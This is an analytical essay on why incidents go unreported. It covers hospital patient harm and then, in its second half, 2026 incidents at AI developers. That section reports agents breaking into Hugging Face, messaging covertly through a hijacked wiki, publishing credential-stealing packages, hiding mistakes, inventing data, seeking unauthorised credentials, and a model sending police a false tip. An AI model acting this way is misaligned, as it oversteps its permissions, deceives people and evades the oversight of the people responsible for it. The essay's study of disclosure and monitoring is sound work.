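*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) compared harm found in patients' records with what hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured. Reviewers drew a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Coders and nurses picked out cases with signs of possible harm, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then read the records of 420 cases and identified 302 harmful events, ranging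 from temporary problems that needed treatment to deaths. The inspector general asked each hospital whether its reporting systems had captured the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability.

The missing 86% does not measure concealment, because the doctors counted any significant harm from medical care, including side effects nobody could have prevented. Hospital administrators thought staff probably did not consider most of the missing events, 62% of all harm events, to be reportable. Staff usually did report events like the other 25%. If the captured events were also of kinds staff usually reported, staff left out nearly two thirds of the harm they clearly should have reported.

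Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 problems with catheters, which suggests that training and habit matter a great deal. Administrators suspected that staff left out familiar kinds of harm because they lacked time or believed somebody else would report it, much like the bystander effect in Hussain and Tangirala's experiments. They did not mention fear, but they were speaking for their staff two years later, and few administrators would volunteer to a federal inspector that their nurses were afraid of them.

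The second comparison covered patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals did not capture half of the harm events among these patients, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that the status of another 16% was unclear.

| | Patients discharged in 2008 | Patients discharged in 2018 |
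|---|---|---|
| Harmful events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting and other surveillance |

The improvement may have little to do with candour, because the second comparison also counted harm that hospitals had found in other ways. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals may have become better at finding harm that nobody reported.

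According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, found another 20% hard to tell apart from the patient's illness, and agreed that they should have captured 8%. By the hospitals' own account, clear failures to follow their reporting rules therefore made up only about 4% of all the harm. Some hospitals kept this figure low by requiring reports only of serious injury or death, which makes it easy to excuse not reporting other harm.

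Hospitals did worse at reporting events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and they reported five. Two of the ten unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. The inspector general attributed much of the underreporting to confusion. One hospital, for example, wrongly believed that a patient had arrived with an infection that had in fact developed there. That may have been an honest mistake, but it could also have benefited the hospital financially, since Medicare adjusts its payments according to hospitals' performance. Fifteen events are too few to show whether confusion or financial interest is the more common reason.

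A legal duty to report may change little if nobody enforces it. *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, a Canadian study of records from 2018 to 2021, identified 302 serious events and found no documented report to health authorities for any of them, before or after a law made reporting compulsory. Denmark's pilots, by contrast, received confidentiality and immunity along with their duty to report.

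### Where fear ranks among the reasons

Surveys of staff differ on how much fear matters. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting* covered about 5,800 trainee doctors, of whom 45% complained about the time a report takes and 32% did not know the criteria for reporting. Expecting punishment was the least common of eight answers, at 6%. But in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 61% of cancer-care staff agreed they didn't want to get into trouble and 59% were worried about legal action. About a third said they lacked time or never got feedback.

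Reviews of many studies usually rank fear first among barriers to reporting. Aljabari and Kadhim (2021), in *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors*, reviewed 30 studies and found that fear of consequences was the most reported barrier, at 63%, compared with 27% for lack of feedback. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* counted 748 mentions of barriers in 110 articles. Of these, 161 concerned fear and 110 concerned the reporting process. Both sets of figures measure how often researchers wrote about a barrier and don't show how many reports it prevented.

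Profession probably explains some of the disagreement. Most of the studies that Aljabari and Kadhim reviewed included nurses, while only about a quarter included doctors. In *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, Jordanian nurses named discipline, blame and forgetfulness as their main barriers. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* describes an Australian survey in which more than half of doctors thought the form took too long or the incident was too trivial, compared with just over 40% of nurses. Yet nurses wrote 31 of the 40 reports in the inspector general's first comparison, so a group can be more afraid than its colleagues and still do most of the reporting.

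The wording of the questions also matters, because nurses and doctors can agree that they worry about lawsuits and still file every report. A better check is to compare people who have reported with people who haven't, which the Japanese survey allows.

| Barrier named by Japanese trainees | Had not reported | Had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting takes time | 39% | 52% |
| Did not know the criteria | 39% | 25% |
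| Did not know the procedure | 29% | 6% |
| No feedback | 7% | 13% |
| Expected punishment | 7% | 6% |

Fear was about as common among trainees who had filed a report as among those who had not, but those who had not were much less likely to know the procedure. Some of that difference arises because filing a report teaches people how to do it. Complaints about time and feedback were more common among those who had reported, so people seem to develop these complaints by using the system rather than avoid it because of them. Trainees may also have less to fear than a senior nurse whose licence is at stake.

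Some staff file no reports because they have noticed nothing to report. In *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments*, 34 of the 46 staff who had filed no report for six months said they had noticed no incident or near miss, and one had chosen not to report.

Fear is widespread in American hospitals. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) cites a survey of 191,977 hospital workers in which more than 45% felt that their mistakes counted against them and 49% felt that a report led managers to write up the person instead of the problem. These are fears of personal consequences, and hardly any of this research examines whether staff worry that a report will close their department.

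### Edmondson's eight units

As a doctoral student at Harvard, Amy Edmondson set out to show that better hospital teams made fewer medication errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) covered eight units in two hospitals. Investigators gathered data on errors from patients' charts and from staff over several months, and a questionnaire measured how well each team worked and how its nurse manager led it. Contrary to her expectation, the units with better leadership had higher recorded error rates.

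Edmondson suspected that these teams were more willing to talk about their errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the questionnaire results, then visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the recorded error rates. Staff in the units with few recorded errors tended to say that their managers blamed them.

Eight units are a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. Good managers might also have taken on harder units, where more went wrong. But the observer's independent ranking makes Edmondson's explanation much more convincing than the questionnaire alone would.

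Edmondson's result means that the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. If one unit makes 20 errors and records 16, while another makes 40 and records eight, a hospital that rewards low counts will reward the second unit, which is more dangerous. The first unit will then have a reason to record fewer errors the next year. Chart reviews are a better measure because staff have less control over the results, though Edmondson's own counts relied partly on what staff were willing to say.

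### Protection for hospitals

Congress tried to reassure hospitals as well as their staff. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital may send reports and analyses of safety events to an outside body called a patient safety organization. That material is confidential, and with limited exceptions a patient's lawyer cannot obtain it for a lawsuit. The Act does not extend this protection to the patient's medical record, which holds the original evidence of an error.

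Twenty years later, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the program had helped individual hospitals but fallen short nationally. More than half of acute care hospitals had joined by 2019. But some hospitals doubted that the protection would hold, partly because state courts interpreted it differently and state inspectors sometimes asked for protected documents. Others feared that the health department would punish them for events they sent to its national database, even though the department cannot see which hospital a report came from. In 2022, only three of the 44 organizations that worked with hospitals supplied data to the database.

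Cost explains some of this, because the organizations must convert their records to a standard format and get little in return. The inspector general also interviewed only four hospitals and five of the organizations, so the extent of the mistrust is uncertain. Still, the Act is a useful warning to anyone designing a safe harbor, because some hospitals evidently distrust even protection guaranteed by statute. American pilots had distrusted a weaker arrangement, immunity offered by the agency that could punish them. Patient advocates had the opposite concern, that hospitals could send an event to a safety organization just to hide it from the family, but the inspector general did not establish how often this happens.

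In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began to investigate injuries, admit its errors to patients and offer compensation when its care had been at fault, while defending care that it considered reasonable. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75.

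The fall in claims is evidence against the belief that admitting errors must lead to many more lawsuits. It is weaker evidence that the program caused the fall, since the study had no comparison hospital and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The health system also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could make offers that a hospital with independent doctors and several insurers would struggle to agree on. The study counted claims, not incident reports, so it cannot show that staff became more willing to speak up.

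*A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz, 2013) describes a heated dispute over whether fear of malpractice suits keeps hospitals from being open about errors. Schwartz's survey and interviews with hospital risk-management staff suggested that suits sometimes revealed problems that hospitals' reporting systems had missed. A complete shield from lawsuits might therefore bring in some additional reports but remove one way hospitals learn about problems.

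### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to a drug cabinet for the sedative Versed. She typed "VE", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name. She overrode the cabinet's controls, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses muscles. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

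Only Vaught went to trial, even though she had told the hospital about the error immediately. Vanderbilt fired her, reached a settlement that barred the patient's family from discussing the error, and failed to make the legally required report to state or federal officials, according to Fortune (2022). Federal inspectors learned of the case in 2018 through an anonymous complaint.

The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage reporting, and an American Hospital Association executive predicted a "chilling effect", as quoted in CRICO's *The verdict in this tragic case will have a chilling effect*. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one academic hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought such publicity might affect prompt reporting, and one expected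 reluctance to report even minor errors. Some would no longer accept spoken orders from doctors, even if that delayed treatment.

These interviews describe fear vividly but include no count of reports. The nurses were often predicting what other nurses would do, and people who volunteer to discuss a frightening case may be more frightened than most.

In the Becker's Hospital Review article *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, however, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic both said that staff reports had risen in the year after the verdict. But the pandemic had eased, and Hackensack had made its reporting software easier to use and begun rewarding staff for reporting near misses, all of which could have increased reporting. Hospitals where reports fell would also have had less reason to talk to a journalist.

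Pennsylvania offers a broader check because it requires hospitals to report all events that cause or could cause harm. *Patient safety trends in 2021* (Kepner and Jones, 2022) gives the total for the year before the verdict, and *Patient safety trends in 2022* (2023) gives the total for the year of the verdict. Kepner and Jones give later totals in *Patient Safety Trends in 2023* (2024), *Patient Safety Trends in 2024* (2025), and *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (2026).

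| Year | Reports from all facilities | Hospital reports per 1,000 patient days |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 288,882 | About 29.5 |
| 2022 (verdict in March) | 256,679 | 27.9 |
| 2023 | 287,997 | 30.0 (first half) |
| 2024 | 315,418 | About 32.5 |
| 2025 | 326,672 | 32.0 (preliminary) |

Kepner notes that the fall in 2022 was the third yearly fall in a row, so the decline began well before the trial. The fall does resemble the predicted chill, and the number of less serious reports fell while serious ones rose, as one might expect if nurses had begun to hide small errors. But when Kepner added the second half of 2022, all of it after the verdict, the year's rate went up slightly instead of down, though late reports may account for some of that. By 2023 the rate was above its 2021 level.

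A large and lasting drop in Pennsylvania is therefore unlikely. A smaller or shorter drop might not show in these totals, and nurses in Tennessee, where prosecutors had brought the case, may have reacted more strongly. The totals also include both events that a nurse could hide and events that several people see, such as falls. In March 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from criminal liability for unintentional harm, so comparing it with neighbouring states could provide a better test.

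Publicity also let other hospitals learn from Murphey's death, which they could not have done if Vanderbilt's silence had lasted. Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in Michigan, used the public investigation records to improve its own drug safety, according to *A failure in the medication delivery system*. Hackensack began requiring five letters instead of one in override searches.

### Heart surgery units that faced closure

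One error rarely closes a hospital, but it can close a small surgical unit. Children's heart surgery is the nearest medical equivalent to a threatened program, because it is prestigious, expensive and dependent on a few surgeons.

The best-documented case is the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. *Learning from Bristol* (2001), the report of a public inquiry, estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. In 1990, Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, wrote to the hospital's chief executive about the death rate, and he later collected figures himself. Senior colleagues resisted the warnings, and operations continued. The inquiry described a "club culture" in which a few people held too much power, and found that nobody outside the hospital was clearly responsible for checking its results.

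Bristol had reasons to protect the unit, which for years received special national funding as one of a few designated centres. But the inquiry found no plot to save it. The surgeons seem to have believed their results would improve with experience and their patients were unusually ill. After the scandal began, Bristol kept the unit and brought in a specialist children's surgeon, and the unit's results improved greatly. Honest reporting in 1990 might have led to the same changes five years sooner.

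Two Florida hospitals stopped heart surgery after earlier warnings about their programs. The Tampa Bay Times' *Heartbroken* (2018) reported that staff at Johns Hopkins All Children's Hospital had warned managers about heart surgery starting in 2015, but surgeons kept operating and the death rate tripled in two years. The hospital suspended the surgery, several leaders resigned, and it later restarted the program. In 2014, an outside expert advised St. Mary's Medical Center in West Palm Beach to stop operating on the youngest babies. St. Mary's closed its program for good in 2015, after CNN reported on infant deaths.

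Staff at each of these hospitals warned managers, who carried on anyway, so protecting the staff who spoke up would not have been enough. It is much harder to establish whether managers resisted because they feared closure, or out of pride, loyalty or honest disagreement about the figures. As with the weapons scandals, we know only about the cases that came out. If everyone in a small unit stayed silent, a run of deaths could pass for bad luck. Published death rates, like New York's for adult heart surgery, would make such a unit easier to notice.

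### Wachter and Pronovost on the limits of no blame

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors prominent in the patient safety movement, argued in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009) that hospitals had taken forgiveness too far. Their main example was hand washing, which many doctors and nurses still neglected after years of training and reminders, although everyone knew that it prevented infections. They thought a no-blame approach was right for most errors, which are slips by careful people, but not for repeated refusal to follow a proven rule.

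They required that the hazard be serious and the evidence for the rule good. The hospital must also first teach staff the rule, remove practical obstacles to following it and set up a fair way of checking compliance. After that, a doctor who persistently fails to wash their hands might lose the right to treat patients for a week.

Defenders of no-blame reply that a hospital will always be tempted to claim it has removed the obstacles its staff face. A nurse with too many patients and a distant sink looks careless to an auditor. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that who draws the line between honest mistakes and misconduct matters more than where it lies. Vaught's case supports this worry. Prosecutors treated her override as reckless, while nurses told Dekeseredy and colleagues that emergencies required overrides every day.

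The two positions are closer than they look, because Wachter and Pronovost wanted hospitals to find violations by watching people, not by reading their reports. If an observer catches a doctor failing to wash, the doctor is no worse off for having reported an error last week. The penalty discourages reporting only if managers respond to a report of an infection by investigating who failed to wash. A hospital could avoid this by using audits for discipline and incident reports for fixing problems, provided that staff believe it will keep the two separate.

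## AI laboratories: which incidents were disclosed, when and why

AI developers store transcripts of what their models do in tests, but outsiders can seldom read them. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and companies breached by AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by using software tools). In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed enough dates for a rough comparison of when incidents happened, when the companies found out and when they told anyone.

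### The breach of Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system. By then, Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible.

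OpenAI also did not know at first that its agents were involved. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files their agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled some. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

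OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's post and within a day of making the connection. That was quick, but it is weak evidence of candour, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server and OpenAI probably could not have kept its part secret for long. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

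OpenAI (2026) stated on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* repeats a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not know what had happened until the attack was over. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's monitoring caught the activity in its own systems and Hugging Face's evidence connected that activity to the break-in.

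OpenAI had earlier warnings, which it described in August. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 staff investigated a test after a monitoring alert and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 other staff took an internal server offline after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the events that led to the Hugging Face breach began the next day.

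OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages, and that such behaviour did not fit the company's existing categories of safety and security incidents. So people inside OpenAI had noticed the problem at least three times, but the information either did not reach senior leaders or did not alarm those who received it. The report does not mention fear of losing the project or pressure to keep the tests running. But a company might omit such factors when explaining its own failure, and nobody independent has checked its account.

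### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outside investigators. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

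OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, from June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from what they published. The investigators state that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's handling of the incident was out of scope, so they could explain much about why the agents attacked Hugging Face but could not examine who at OpenAI knew what in May and June.

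The investigators also admit in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who depends on invitations may lose access by reporting bad news, a problem much like the developer's. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB.

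The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

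OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on July 23 and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27, although it could not reach one of them, and published its account on July 30.

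The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Without the disclosure, perhaps nobody would ever have known except Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it was using. That makes this disclosure better evidence of candour than OpenAI's. But Anthropic published nine days after a rival had admitted something worse, which was less damaging than going first would have been. Its post ends with a list of four ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's.

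Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to the three incidents, about one run in 23,500. The review took two days to find incidents that nobody had noticed, although the transcripts from April had been available for about three months. That delay reflects less well on the company than the low incident rate. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular had known of the mistake in the test setup.

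Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had seen odd activity before July 23. In a September 2 letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered and had withheld its logs. An answer would show whether the April incidents went undetected, as Anthropic maintains, or someone saw a warning and did not pass it on.

The review also missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR, SecurityWeek reports. The batch contained evidence of a fourth break-in, from January, which the company disclosed in September. METR's inquiry thus improved detection before METR reached any conclusions, because it made Anthropic assemble its records. In one other case, a government body was the first to disclose the incident. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions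 on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### RubyGems and the German wiki

In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, though it did report the Hugging Face breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. LawAI suggests that unclear law may partly explain this. It adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

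Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* describes hundreds of malicious packages appearing on RubyGems over two days in May. It does not mention OpenAI but probably describes the same incident. If so, volunteers and staff at RubyGems spent hours fighting an attack without knowing where it came from. Early notice from OpenAI would have helped them, if anybody at OpenAI knew.

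The case that looks most like deliberate silence involves a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring and used to send one another messages. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks and confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. A European Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI filed before Reuters published, it had kept the incident from the public but not from its regulator; otherwise, the press probably prompted the filing.

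### OpenAI's deadlines

On September 16, nine days after Nolan's article, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a procedure for future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, invented missing data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use and uploaded files to public websites. The first of these incidents had happened about 11 months earlier, in October.

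Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, take longer. The Hugging Face, RubyGems and German wiki incidents all involved other organisations, so the fixed deadlines might not have applied to any of them. OpenAI may also delay publication for security and legal reasons.

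Still, outsiders can now hold OpenAI to a stated practice. Before September 16, it was hard to say whether the company had under-reported an event that no law clearly covered, but if it now waits a month to disclose a simple case, it will have broken its own rule. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

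On September 26 Axios reported that tens of thousands of events were under investigation. An automated search of old transcripts flags anything suspicious, so the figure is not a count of hidden incidents. Many of the flagged events may turn out to be harmless or repeats of the same mistake. The figure does suggest that the few incidents with published dates came from a much larger set that nobody had finished reviewing.

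### Visa applications and a false tip

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic's model submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August. They report that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on October 8. Anthropic published its account late the next day. By these dates, most of the delay before disclosure came before Anthropic discovered the applications, and it then took a week or two to notify the department.

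In July, another Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic detected the tip in late September. The company told the police on October 7, and they announced the tip before Anthropic published its account, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports. The police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip, Hoefer writes.

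Anthropic did not name the agencies in its own account because some of those affected asked it not to. It considered these incidents less serious than the break-ins. The White House task force called its demand for immediate disclosure "not optional" but did not specify a penalty for developers that ignore it.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Affected party told | Made public | Who spoke first |
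|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face |
| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | Unclear | September | Anthropic |
| RubyGems packages (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | Unclear | Probably May, without OpenAI's name | Probably RubyGems |
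| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Unclear | Unclear | By September 7 | Reuters |
| Six cases of misbehaviour (OpenAI) | From October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | September 16 | OpenAI |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 | Anthropic and US officials, the same day |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | October 7 | October 9 | Philadelphia police |

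In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before detection. The April break-ins went undetected for about three months and were published six days after they were found. The visa applications and the tip went undetected for between one and four months and were published about two weeks after they were found. If these dates are right, better monitoring would have led to much earlier disclosure, while protection for people who report incidents would have changed little. However, each company decides what counts as the date of detection. OpenAI could give July 19 as the date it detected the activity behind the Hugging Face breach, even though its staff had seen related behaviour in May.

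### What cancellation means for an AI developer

One customer could cancel the A-12, but a large AI developer has many models and customers, so it is less obvious what would end its program. A court could order it to stop, the company could abandon a model, or public pressure could force a general pause. All three possibilities came up in the autumn of 2026.

The closest thing to a cancellation threat is a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on November 12. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The incidents in the table involve only two of the five defendants, so a developer can evidently face such a suit without a public record like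 those two companies' records. But the plaintiffs rely partly on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, which gives executives a reason to say less about danger.

California sued OpenAI four days later. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Silence would not have protected OpenAI from the suit for long, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was looking for the attacker. But Hoefer warns that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. OpenAI's technical report contained such a statement in its admission about early signals, and a vaguer report would have given the state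 less to work with.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The testers' bad news about an important product reached the people who could stop the release. The setback was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

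Both industry insiders and critics of the industry called for a pause. In his September letter, Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold back training and releases until METR had finished its review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

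### What happened to those who disclosed

No program ended. The harshest measure was OpenAI's decision on July 25 to stop training and using the research model that had done most of the damage at Hugging Face, along with models derived from it. OpenAI had never planned to release that research model. According to Casar, OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic temporarily paused some training and cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal tests after the October incidents.

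The companies imposed these measures on themselves. So far, the payoff model's k (the chance that an accident ends the program) and c (the chance that a report does) have both turned out to be low. That makes 2026 a poor test of whether fear of cancellation keeps developers quiet, because by the autumn neither company had much reason to think an incident would end its program. They had less evidence in July, when nobody knew how governments would react to AI agents breaking into another company.

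Disclosure did have negative consequences short of cancellation. After Anthropic voluntarily disclosed three incidents, Congressman Casar demanded logs and sent a list of questions, then wrote a second letter calling the company's answers insufficient. A developer that had found the same incidents and said nothing would not have received these letters. Casar's questions were reasonable, and an independent investigator would ask several of them. But if only developers that disclose incidents have to answer such questions, others can see that keeping quiet is easier.

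### Other reasons for silence and for speaking

Fear of cancellation may explain some of the silences, but it is probably not the main reason. In Anthropic's cases, the company mostly seems not to have detected the incidents. That does not fully excuse it, since it had stored the transcripts and could have searched them earlier. Managers may prefer not to look for a problem they would then have to deal with, as GAO found with weapons tests. Nothing published shows that Anthropic made such a choice, and its long delay could equally be due to too few staff or a belief that the tests were sealed off from the internet.

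Unclear legal duties are a plausible explanation for the RubyGems case, because European law's definition of a serious incident fits a hacked or stolen model poorly and a model that hacks others even less well. They are a weaker explanation for the German wiki case. OpenAI could have told the wiki's owner or the public without being legally required to, and it did eventually file a European report. It may have wanted to finish investigating, to avoid more bad headlines after Hugging Face, or to protect itself in court. Its lawyers could have recommended silence for any of these reasons even if no one worried that the company's program would end.

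Financial incentives can push a developer to disclose incidents or to hide them. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October, according to a photo caption in Hoefer's article. A company about to sell shares does not want alarming news, but the risk of being sued for hiding it, as in Marinovic and Varas's model, gives the company a reason to disclose that has little to do with safety.

A disclosure can also advertise what a model can do, whereas a carmaker's crash report would not normally promote the car. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI described the breach as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", argued that its models' theoretical abilities worked in the real world, and invited security teams to apply for access to the models. That might appeal to buyers of security software.

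This motive explains the tone of that statement better than disclosure in general. Anthropic stressed that its models had used basic techniques against weak defences. The September cases of hidden mistakes and invented data would hardly impress customers, and Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought ordinary precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Hugging Face also had something to promote. It said that commercial models' safety filters had blocked its investigation and that it had used a freely downloadable model instead, the kind its platform exists to share. Each company's account can be accurate even if it also served to promote its products.

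One disclosure also seems to lead to others. OpenAI made a connection it had missed after Hugging Face published its post, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its transcripts within two days. This resembles the unravelling that economists predict, in which silence looks suspicious once others have disclosed. But it depended on the victim, Hugging Face, noticing the attack and publishing first. The organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered could not have started this sequence, because they had noticed nothing.

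### The dismissal of three researchers

On October 9, the day Anthropic published its account, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

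Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company that lets evaluators in still needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and staff can break those rules with good intentions. A company could also enforce a confidentiality policy strictly against the people whose messages were most inconvenient.

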